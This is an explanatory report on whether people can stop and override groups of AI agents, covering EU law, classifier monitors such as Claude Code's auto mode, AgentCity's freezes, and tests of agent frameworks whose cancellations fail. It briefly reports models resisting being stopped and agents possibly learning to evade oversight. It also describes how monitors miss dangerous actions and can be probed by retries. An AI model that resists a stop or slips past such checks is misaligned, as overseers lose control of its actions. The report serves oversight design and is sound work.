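Final review could provide the power to override an output, because that power applies once the output exists, but the power to intervene and interrupt applies while the system is running. The reference to a safe state resolves the problem of the second payment, at least in principle, because a stop at 14:11 that left the first transfer unrecorded would be hard to describe as safe.

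Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to intervene at any time, but it does not generally oblige anyone to approve individual steps or to watch without a break. Its one fixed approval point applies when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor who needs her manager's permission to press the stop button would probably not meet that standard.

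### Where Article 14 falls short for groups of agents

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act regulates AI systems but does not legally define an agent. They regard this as a deliberate choice, so that the law does not need a new definition whenever the technology changes. But it leaves open what counts as "the system" when several agents work together. If the insurer builds four agents and buys the payment agent from another company, it may be running one system or two. Each part could have a working stop button without any single button stopping the whole claim. Article 14 does not explicitly require that halting an orchestrator also halt its sub-agents or recall a transfer waiting in a queue. Its right to reverse an output is also little help once a payment has settled.

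Detailed standards could fill some of these gaps, but when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the standard on human oversight was still a confidential draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could lead an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent system cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

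Many agents fall outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals but not ordinary household claims, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the burst-pipe system. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market. A similar law in Australia or Britain might therefore not have covered either incident.

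### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to the main group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting date for that group as 2 December 2027.

This group covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A grace period generally exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agent software changes often, so the insurer might have to decide whether a new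 model or payment tool counts as such a change.

An organisation that wants its supervisors to have these powers before December 2027 will have to provide them by choice, by contract or under some other law.

### The Singapore Consensus and the British proposal

The Singapore Consensus is not binding, but its companion report deals with agents directly and drew on information from leading developers. Its principle of human oversight calls for structured human decisions at "defined intervention points", which organisations should choose according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval before an action, live monitoring and review in batches all count. On its own, this principle would allow an insurer to require human approval for payments and leave everything else to the agents.

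A separate principle, interruptibility, goes further. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Together the two principles amount to the moderate position, in which people make decisions at selected points and have a right to step in at all others. The report also assigns a duty that Article 14 leaves open. Where agents delegate to sub-agents, whoever runs the orchestration should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. For the burst-pipe claim, this duty would fall to the insurer, even if it had bought the payment agent elsewhere.

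China's official AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. Both would let people stop a system while it is running, which they could not do if their only power were to approve the result at the end.

The British proposal is broader and less specific. In a statement on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

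"Always" suggests continuous authority, but controlling AI as a whole differs from having the right to interrupt a particular task. A government could claim to keep humans in control by licensing developers, requiring a stop button or having a person sign off on each important decision. The compact would have to specify who can stop the payment agent, and until when, to settle anything about the 4,000 euros.

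## The case for rules set in advance and enforced by software

A third group would have people set limits on the agents' actions before the pipe bursts. Software would apply those limits to each action, and people would later judge the consequences and improve the rules. If the 4,000-euro transfer is within the limits, it goes out at 14:10 whether or not a supervisor is watching.

### Why leave individual cases to software

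The most common reason for setting rules in advance is speed. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a security conference in March that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against an attack by agents. A breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. The argument is strong in cyber defence, where an attacker gains from every second of delay, but weaker for the burst pipe, because the customer loses little if her payment is sent at 14:30.

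TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Ruan and Zhang calculate how long it would take to inspect such systems. A task that uses 50 small programs, each connected to three others, has 150 connections, which would take 12.5 hours to check at five minutes each. Four such tasks running at once would need 50 hours of checking, although the agents might finish all four in under two hours.

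People also check software poorly when it is usually right. *The Authority Gap*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, argues that a strategy has already failed if it relies on someone spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line agent log. It proposes that people audit the rules instead of individual transactions, and calls this "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a looser use of the term than in the weapons debate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may deserve approval.

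*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) gives an economic reason for enforcing rules through software. An agent that stops to check its work is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so cautious agents lose business. If the shared infrastructure imposes the same checks on every agent, cautious agents are no longer at a disadvantage. Ruan therefore looks for safety in institutions rather than in better training of each model.

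Security professionals disagree about how far to rely on rules set in advance and enforced by software. *RSA 2026*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, describes an emerging model in which agents must stop for a person's cryptographic signature before a financial transfer or any other high-risk operation. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), security leaders at a conference in August also wanted human oversight of high-risk actions, along with narrow permissions for each agent. In a poll that ISACA previewed, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Their organisations have good reason to want limits that work without human action, and also to find out how to halt their systems manually.

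### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode for programmers who would otherwise switch off permission prompts altogether. A classifier, in this case a language model that returns a verdict of "allow" or "block", takes over the approvals. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through without the classifier. These include reading and searching files. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review them later with version control. Auto mode drops blanket permissions that would let the agent run any code it likes.
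2. Other actions go to the classifier before they run. Examples are commands to the operating system, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.
3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its tools. It checks the action against more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for.
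4. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process.

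The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user has already agreed. It also doesn't see tool results, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page the agent reads. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. In Anthropic's tests, including both the explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

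A claims system built this way would gain that protection but miss some errors. If the document agent adds the plumber's estimate to the invoice, the classifier receives only the supervisor's instruction to settle the claim and a transfer of 4,000 euros, so it does not detect that the two bills are for the same repair. The design works well for checking whether someone authorised an action, but it has little means of checking whether the figures behind the action are right.

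Delegation needs its own checks because the orchestrator's instruction looks to a sub-agent like a request from the user, and anything the orchestrator invents therefore appears authorised. Auto mode runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, and can block the delegation. When the sub-agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything it did, but by then the sub-agent has already acted, and a bad verdict only adds a warning for the orchestrator.

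### The errors Anthropic reports

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary work by its staff, real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

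The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. These figures date from the launch of auto mode, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may not describe later versions. The 17% figure represents about nine cases in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this might overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a supervisor at the insurer might write "please settle this one quickly", and a classifier could treat that as permission to skip the fraud check.

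Letting the agent continue after a block adds to the risk. If it tries three versions of a dangerous action, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. A classifier would probably treat similar attempts alike, which would bring the figure closer to 17%.

Anthropic considers auto mode's classifier a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action. It does not present auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using the mode in isolated environments. An insurer that followed this advice would probably not let such a classifier release payments on its own.

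### AgentCity's separation of powers

A classifier like this works when one company controls all the agents. Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for agents with different owners, none of whom can impose rules on the rest. Ruan and Zhang worry that such a group could plan the work, carry it out and evaluate it without any outsider understanding what it had done. They call this a "Logic Monopoly" and propose to divide it as constitutions divide state power. Agents make the working rules, software executes them and people judge the results.

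AgentCity's rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. People write the basic contracts, which agents cannot change. Within those limits, agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. AgentCity therefore leaves much more of the rule-making to agents than auto mode does.

Suppose the insurer's agents and a repair firm's agents handle the burst pipe together. The process would run roughly like this:

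1. The registrar, a clerk agent supplied by the system, checks each agent's identity and ties it to a human owner. The agent deposits a stake, which it can lose through misconduct. If its reputation score is too low, it cannot take part.
2. The agents draft rules for the job, such as a budget of 4,000 euros and a deadline for the repair. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and at least 60% of the agents must vote. Software rejects any proposal that breaks the basic contracts.
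3. Another clerk agent enters the approved figures into a ready-made contract, and a program checks that they match what the agents voted for.
4. Agents bid for the work, and the winners carry it out. Each must lodge a tamper-evident record of its actions before anyone evaluates the result.
5. Software checks routine results by itself, compares several independent attempts at more valuable ones, and sends disputed ones to a person.
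6. If an agent has broken the rules, people can freeze it or take part of its stake. The loss falls on the owner.

The theory depends mostly on the last step. Ruan and Zhang expect owners who stand to lose money to control their agents, so that the whole group behaves acceptably. This assumes that most owners act in good faith. An owner willing to accept the loss can keep misbehaving until someone detects it.

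### Automatic freezes

AgentCity stops agents without waiting for a person. A monitoring module compares an agent's output with that agent's last 20 tasks. It freezes the agent if two separate scoring models both place the output more than two standard deviations from the usual pattern. More than 40 tool calls or 120 messages on one step also trigger a freeze. A local program halts the agent without waiting for the blockchain to record the decision, and saves the agent's memory as evidence. If the number of freezes within 20 minutes reaches a threshold, three by default, the whole task stops.

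Comparing an agent with its own past behavior can be misleading. A document agent that has always added estimates to invoices looks normal when it does so again, and a correct response to an unusual claim may look suspicious.

False alarms could also bring back the workload the rules were supposed to remove. Ruan and Zhang expect a false-alarm rate of about 2.28% if the scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption they have not yet confirmed. If that rate applied separately to each of 40 steps, a faultless claim would have a 60% chance (1 − 0.9772⁴⁰) of at least one false freeze. Requiring two scorers to agree should reduce that chance, but a person still has to resolve every freeze that remains.

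### Who sits on the Override Panel

The Override Panel, a group of human adjudicators, resolves freezes. Its members must register in the system as "MONITOR-type" agents, although they are human. Each puts up a stake and signs decisions with a personal cryptographic key. The system needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven.

After a freeze, an adjudicator can declare a false alarm and let the work resume, amend the instructions for that step, give the step to another agent, or end the task. The panel can also change the basic rules and order sanctions. It cannot propose the agents' working rules or start work itself.

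Software monitors the panel in turn, raising an alert if a member approves more than 95% of cases or more than 20 in a row. Two alerts about the same person freeze the system. This is an unusual defence against bribery and approval fatigue, but it assumes that honest adjudicators approve 70% to 85% of cases. If nearly all cases deserved approval, a conscientious panel would regularly trigger alerts.

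No results from a full-scale test of this seem to have been published yet. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 runs with 200 agents each to compare the full system with weaker versions, and further runs with up to 1,000 agents. In April 2026 the experiments were still under way, and the paper reported only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The experiment also replaces the adjudicators with a program that follows fixed decision rules, so even good results would not show whether real people on the panel would decide well or in time.

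### Cases the rules did not foresee

The customer's call at 14:06 about her landlord's insurer is one such case. The transfer is below the 5,000-euro limit, goes to the right account and matches the supervisor's instruction, so the software will send it unless somebody has written a rule about double insurance.

One reply is to forbid whatever nobody has expressly allowed. Auto mode does this by treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This protects the insurer from surprising actions by agents, but here the payment is exactly what the supervisor asked for, and the surprise comes from outside.

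A better reply is that an insurer can use a loss to improve its rules. Stopping one transfer saves 4,000 euros, while adding a check for a second insurer protects every later claim, including those that arrive when no staff are on duty. For an insurer with thousands of similar claims, the check may be worth far more than the stopped transfer. This reply fails when a single loss is too large to accept for the sake of a better rule, and it gives the insurer no reason to ignore the phone call.

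### Shared blind spots

At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could act as the agent. A model that misreads an instruction while working may misread it again while checking. The agent and classifier would then provide much less protection than two independent layers.

Anthropic's partial answer is that the classifier works from different input, which excludes the argument that led the agent astray. The 17% miss rate also reflects some blind spots the classifier and agent share, because it was measured on real mistakes by Claude. However, those 52 cases entered the test only because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test omits mistakes that people also missed.

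Ruan and Zhang would reduce the problem by using models from several providers, but simple limits avoid it altogether. A program that blocks any payment above 5,000 euros does not interpret the supervisor's intentions, so it cannot misinterpret them. However, it also cannot distinguish a justified payment of 4,000 euros from a mistaken one. Anyone setting rules in advance must therefore choose between predictable limits that ignore context and classifiers that use context but make mistakes.

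Even exact rules can be hard for people to check. AgentCity relies on the idea that an agent's reasoning is opaque but the contracts it produces can be inspected. Yet Ruan and Zhang estimate, though they have not measured it, that a human reviewer would find a deliberately hidden fault in a contract's logic only 30% to 50% of the time. This suggests that publishing a rule does not make it understandable to the person who must approve it.

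### Changing a bad rule during a task

Suppose someone enters the payment limit as 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, and the insurer notices while 200 claims are in progress. The software will enforce the wrong limit just as it would the right one, so somebody must be able to correct the limit before the claims are finished.

Supporters of advance rules can accept this and still object to casual changes. A supervisor with a queue of waiting customers may be tempted to loosen a limit that is working as intended. AgentCity lets people change the basic rules, but each change needs an adjudicator's signature and leaves a permanent record, and more than three changes in 30 days that weaken the rules trigger an alert. If too few adjudicators are available, one senior member can act alone, and an automatic audit follows. This procedure suits a rule that is too strict, because a delay in correcting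 it mainly wastes time. With the 50,000-euro limit, the insurer would want to stop payments before discussing the correction.

### What remains of human override

Both designs keep a person within reach while the work is under way.

| | Auto mode | AgentCity |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Anthropic supplies defaults, and the user can adapt them | People set the basic rules, and agents set the terms of each task |
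| When software calls a person | After three blocks in a row or 20 in total | After a freeze, or when a result needs human review |
| What happens if nobody answers | The agent stays stopped, or the process ends if there is no user interface | A result awaiting review fails once a backup group has also run out of time |

A person can also step in without a prompt from the software. Claude Code users can interrupt a session, and AgentCity's adjudicators can follow the work on a dashboard and freeze an agent. Most supporters of advance rules therefore accept human authority during a task but object to its frequent use. ASIS International comes closest to rejecting that authority, because a person who audits only rules has no obvious way to stop a single payment. Ruan's earlier version of the separation of powers, by contrast, puts independent checks, with escalation to a judicial body, before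 any irreversible action.

However, AgentCity takes the power away from the person who would most expect to have it. Its conflict-of-interest rule bars adjudicators from deciding cases that involve an agent they are linked to, so the claims supervisor, whose company owns the payment agent, could watch the transfer but could not use the panel's powers to stop it. The payment agent also could not leave the register until the task was over. The insurer could presumably switch off its own agent, but the system would record a missed deadline and take part of its stake.

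## Whether a stop order actually stops the agents

A supervisor who rejects or cancels a payment depends on software to carry out her decision, even after the screen confirms it. That software may be built on an agent framework, which schedules agents' steps, passes results between them and offers ready-made functions such as approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether supervisors can rely on six of these frameworks to carry out such decisions, and each failed at least one test.

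In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. When the unstopped system was agentic, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it, not the legal authority.

### Four conditions for a stop

Khan sets a condition for each of the ways in which a framework lets people stop the work:

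1. **Approval:** while the system waits for a decision, none of the actions under human control takes effect.
2. **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
3. **Resumption:** when work resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
4. **Cancellation and time limits:** once the system has reported that a task is cancelled or out of time, nothing more from that task takes effect.

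All four conditions apply at the commit point. An agent may keep drafting a transfer after a cancellation, as long as the transfer is never sent to the bank. The pause can be any length, and the conditions don't require anyone to make a decision, so a system that held every payment forever would meet them.

### How a stop fails on one claim

Suppose the payment agent and the letters agent work in parallel. The 4,000-euro payment needs approval, and the framework pauses only the payment agent's branch, though the supervisor assumes that nothing will go out until she decides. While she reads the file, the letters agent emails the customer that the money is on its way. Then the customer calls to say that her landlord's insurer has already paid. The supervisor rejects the payment, but the customer now has a written promise of it. Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two branches belong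 to the same step of the workflow.

Resuming can cause a different loss. Suppose one step sends the customer an emergency advance of 500 euros and then asks for approval of the remaining 3,500. When the supervisor approves, LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, runs that step again from its beginning. The advance goes out twice, and the insurer pays 4,500 euros instead of 4,000. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns developers in its documentation that any code before the pause runs again. Developers can avoid the double payment by putting the advance in its own step.

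The danger with cancellation is a false report. The supervisor cancels the claim at 14:09 and the screen shows "cancelled", but the program that handles bank transfers is still running and sends the money at 14:10. A time limit can mislead in the same way. If the system reports that a transfer has timed out when it went through, a clerk may reasonably send it again, and the insurer pays the claim twice.

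In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes interrupting a 30-second command in Joshi's own desktop agent software. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its work.

### Results for the six frameworks

Khan used small test programs with no language model in them, so that the results depended only on the framework. Each program recorded when its action took effect, and Khan fixed in advance what would count as a failure. The results apply to versions current in July 2026.

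| Framework | Parallel actions wait for approval | Resuming repeats nothing | Nothing lands after cancellation | Nothing lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Failed | Failed | Failed for some tools | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Passed | Failed for some tools | Failed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Passed | Failed for some tools | Passed, or refused to set the limit |
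| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Failed | Action landed, and the timeout was reported late |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Every framework that failed to hold parallel actions also failed the rejection test, because a rejection can't stop an email that has already been sent. Neither test applies to CrewAI, because it asks for human feedback after a tool has run. Python LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside.

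Whether a framework can cancel a running tool depends on how the tool runs, which the supervisor cannot see. In Python, a framework can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, but not one that runs on a separate thread (the "some tools" in the table). Two payment tools that look identical on the supervisor's screen could therefore respond differently to the same button. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools that regularly hand back control ran to completion.

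The passes show that designers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work, so resuming does not repeat it. OpenAI's framework does not let developers set its time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt. This is inconvenient for developers, but it avoids giving supervisors the false impression that the limit would stop the tool.

Framework developers could fairly answer that parallel branches are meant to run independently and that nobody told the software to hold the email. Khan accepts this as a general design principle, and describes the failures as a mismatch between what people expect and what they get, whether or not the failures count as bugs. The expectation is easy to form because LangChain tells developers using the JavaScript version that the graph, its term for a workflow, "waits indefinitely" for a response. Khan found no framework documentation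 warning that parallel actions continue in the meantime.

### Which actions escape

LangGraph works in rounds. It starts every step that is ready, waits for all of them to finish and then begins the next round. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval, and recorded what took effect while the approval was pending:

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
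|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Dependent on the approval | 0 of 363 |

The customer's email would therefore go out every time if it was due in the same round as the approval, but would wait if it was due one round later. A quicker supervisor could not stop the email in the first case, because the action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. Pauses of up to two seconds gave the same result as no pause.

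A designer can prevent this leak by making the letters agent wait for the payment decision. The claim then takes a little longer, and somebody has to find every other pair of actions with the same problem. Khan argues that if branches run at the same time and an approval pauses only its own branch, designers have only three choices: make the other branches wait, let some of their actions take effect before the approval is decided, or have a component outside the schedule check each action before it takes effect. None of the frameworks tested makes the other branches wait.

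### How often models trigger the leak

This weakness causes no harm until an agent requests several actions at once. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had produced such requests in earlier trials, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model made its requests one at a time and had none. Whenever a model requested the actions together, an action took effect during the pause, so the models differed only in how often they made such requests.

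The resulting rate of 18% is a poor guide to ordinary work for two reasons. Khan picked tasks likely to cause trouble, and Khan's workflow ran the consequential action in parallel with the approval instead of after it. In these tasks, the models requested one consequential action, such as a transfer, together with harmless lookups. If an insurer attached the approval to the payment itself, the same requests would let the lookups go ahead while the payment waited. The danger for the insurer is a request for two consequential actions when only one needs approval.

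Models mostly avoided the pattern on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. In 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools, Khan found that they tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Of the 71 batches of requests that included a change, none also included a lookup. GPT-4o put two or more changes in the same batch in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude did so in none of its 19. Claude's sample is small, and a model that did this 10% of the time would still have about a one-in-seven chance of showing no examples in 19 batches.

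The task matters as much as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two changes, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Paying a claim and telling the customer is the same kind of job. Such jobs are not unusual. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may combine requests more or less often.

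There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public reports of stop failures across three software projects. Six were about actions repeated after resuming, two about cancelled work that continued, and five about parallel approvals. None of those five describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. This may mean that such cases are rare, or that people who reject a payment seldom check which other actions took effect in the meantime.

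### SoundGate

Models have sometimes resisted being stopped, so a stop order must be enforced by controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass, as Perez concludes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that powerful models have difficulty handling interruptions during long tasks on websites, even when they don't resist. The framework tests give reason not to rely on the surrounding software either.

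Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside both the model and the framework. Before a tool acts on the outside world, it has to submit the action to SoundGate, and it goes ahead only if the answer is "release". The request names the run, meaning one execution of a task such as a claim. It also names the action and indicates whether a person must approve it. SoundGate then works through these checks in order:

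1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in that run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has already rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until an authorised person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Suppose the insurer has marked both the payment and the customer's email as needing approval. Both wait for approval while the other agents keep reading files and drafting text. After the telephone call, the supervisor can reject the two actions or cancel the whole run. Either choice prevents both the payment and the email from going out.

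SoundGate holds individual actions, so the email waits only because the insurer marked it for approval. If only the payment needed approval, the email would go out immediately and the customer would receive the same promise as before. A developer could get much the same result by giving the email its own approval inside the framework, though LangGraph still has an open issue about handling two pending approvals in one step.

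SoundGate protects better against late and repeated actions. It refuses any further action from a cancelled run, whatever the action is named. It can recognise a repeat only if the same action has the same name each time, such as "advance on claim 217". If the payment agent gave a second attempt a new name, SoundGate would treat it as a separate payment and could release both.

Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, and no action escaped. The gate also blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks, including CrewAI's late actions after cancellation and timeout.

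### What the gate costs

An exchange with SoundGate takes about 53 microseconds when the gate keeps its records in memory. If it first writes each decision to disk, so that the record survives a crash, the delay is typically 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays would be negligible for a supervisor who needs a minute to read the file. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes. It added about one millisecond to each change, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds.

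Connecting a framework takes 22 lines of Python, or 42 of JavaScript. Khan points out that it takes more work to find every tool in an organisation's software that can change something outside it.

The gate also creates a new point of failure. Tools must refuse to act when they can't reach it, so an outage would delay every payment, including correct ones. A request that nobody answers would wait indefinitely unless the insurer set a deadline after which a program rejects it. For a 4,000-euro claim, a late payment is usually easier to fix than a mistaken one.

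### What Khan verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to establish that a program's rules never permit certain outcomes. Khan applied it to SoundGate's decision rules. Under those rules, the gate never releases a rejected action, the same named action twice, a held action without approval, or anything from a run after it has been cancelled.

One computer-checked proof covers requests that arrive one after another. An exhaustive search of about 75 million states of a small system, in which requests, approvals and cancellations overlap, found no violation. A further proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions. These three checks apply to a mathematical model of the rules, so Khan also compared the model with the working program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. A separate tool checked the program for errors when two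 threads use it at the same time.

Testing and model checking exposed two errors in earlier versions, one of which could have released a held action twice. But the proofs do not cover the operating system, the network or the judgement of the person who approves the payment.

### No way round the gate

All these results depend on every outside action passing through SoundGate. If the insurer's developers connect the payment and email tools to it but forget the text-message tool, the letters agent can still promise the money by text. Nobody would receive a warning, because the gate has no record of actions that never reach it.

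Khan offers a program that searches the code for tools that aren't connected to the gate, but it can miss calls that the software builds while running. A stronger method is to have the operating system block the agents' tools from all network access except to the gate. The forgotten text-message tool would then fail the first time an agent used it, and a developer would notice. Khan tested this arrangement with all five Python frameworks. Actions that avoid the network, such as writing to a shared folder from which another program makes payments, are not covered and need separate restrictions.

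### The comparison with Temporal

An insurer might try to avoid the problem by moving its agents to sturdier software such as Temporal, which runs long business processes that must survive crashes. Temporal records each completed step, so after a failure it can continue from the record without repeating those steps.

Khan put Temporal through the same four kinds of test, with its automatic retries switched off so they could not affect the result. Temporal passed the resumption test. Even when Khan shut down the program doing the work and had a new one replay the entire history, the action took effect only once. In the insurance example, the customer would receive one advance of 500 euros.

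The other tests had less favourable results. An action on a parallel branch took effect while Temporal was waiting for approval, although its makers never suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but one that did not report back completed its action after the cancellation. Actions also took effect after Temporal had reported a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour for cancellations and timeouts.

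Temporal therefore protects the insurer against paying twice after a restart, but not against sending the email too early. Khan attached SoundGate to Temporal with about 20 lines of code, and the gate held the parallel action until the decision. A company building a new system may still prefer Temporal for its reliability, but would need a separate check on outgoing actions.

### Stopping with work half finished

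A gate can block only the steps it has not yet let through, and some payments take several steps. Suppose the insurer pays the plumber by card, with one request to reserve 2,000 euros and another to collect them. If the supervisor approves the first request and rejects the second, the 2,000 euros stay reserved until someone releases them.

After a stop, somebody first has to find out what happened. If the connection to the bank breaks, the error shows only that no confirmation arrived, and the money may still have moved. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes this point about remote services in general. Joshi recommends recording an interrupted action as "outcome unknown, check before repeating" and keeping "not run" for actions that never started. A clerk who finds that wording in the file of an approved claim with no recorded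 payment would check with the bank before sending another 4,000 euros. It would be safer still if the bank rejected a second payment with the same reference, but the insurer cannot create that protection by improving its own records.

The next task is to undo or make good what has already happened. In what software engineers call the saga pattern, developers divide a long process into small steps and pair each with a compensating step:

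| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Reserve 4,000 euros in the claims budget | Release the reserve |
| Promise the customer payment by email | Send a correction |
| Transfer the money | Ask for it back |

If the supervisor stops the claim after the email, the system sends the correction and then releases the reserve. Treating the whole claim as an all-or-nothing transaction works badly when the work lasts hours or days, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains in its case for compensation.

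Compensating steps can also fail or lack permission. A supervisor who revokes the payment agent's access to the bank may remove its ability to request the money back. If she cancels the run in SoundGate, the gate will block everything from that run, including the correction email, so someone has to send the correction as a new task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. This would save time after an ordinary cancellation, but it would be a poor arrangement if the supervisor stopped the agents because she no longer trusts their emails. In that case, a clerk should write the correction.

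Some systems ask a language model to find the compensating step and fill in its details, but *RAC* warns that the model may invent them. For payments, the insurer would do better to list each action with its compensating step in advance, even though no list will cover every case.

The choice is harder when agents work in parallel. Suppose the document agent corrects the loss from 4,000 to 2,000 euros, and the letters agent tells the customer the new figure. If the system then undoes the document agent's work, the file shows 4,000 euros again and the letter is wrong. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The supervisor could then start from the disputed invoice and find each payment and letter that relied on it.

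### When stopping does more harm than continuing

An abrupt halt can itself be dangerous, as it can be with older machines. Perez compares the emergency stop on an escalator, which can injure riders if someone presses it needlessly, with the shutdown of a chemical plant. Cutting the plant's power at the wrong moment may release heat, pressure or toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train also affects the trains behind it. Safety standards for machinery distinguish between cutting power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

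Agents need both kinds of stop. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that arranges repairs. The agent cancels one plumber to book another who can come sooner, but the supervisor stops all the agents between the two steps. The customer now has no plumber, and water is still running into her kitchen.

A simple comparison shows when the agent should finish. Let *h* be the expected harm per minute if it continues, *t* the number of minutes until it reaches a safe stopping point, and *C* the expected cost of stopping where it is. Continuing to that point is better when

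*h* × *t* < *C*.

The agent should finish the new booking if that takes 2 minutes, the expected harm from letting the agent continue (*h*) is 10 euros a minute, and a missed repair would cost 1,000 euros. The expected harm would then be 20 euros, which is less than the cost of the missed repair. But if the agent is sending customers' addresses to strangers, *h* may be so large that the supervisor should stop it at once and call a plumber herself.

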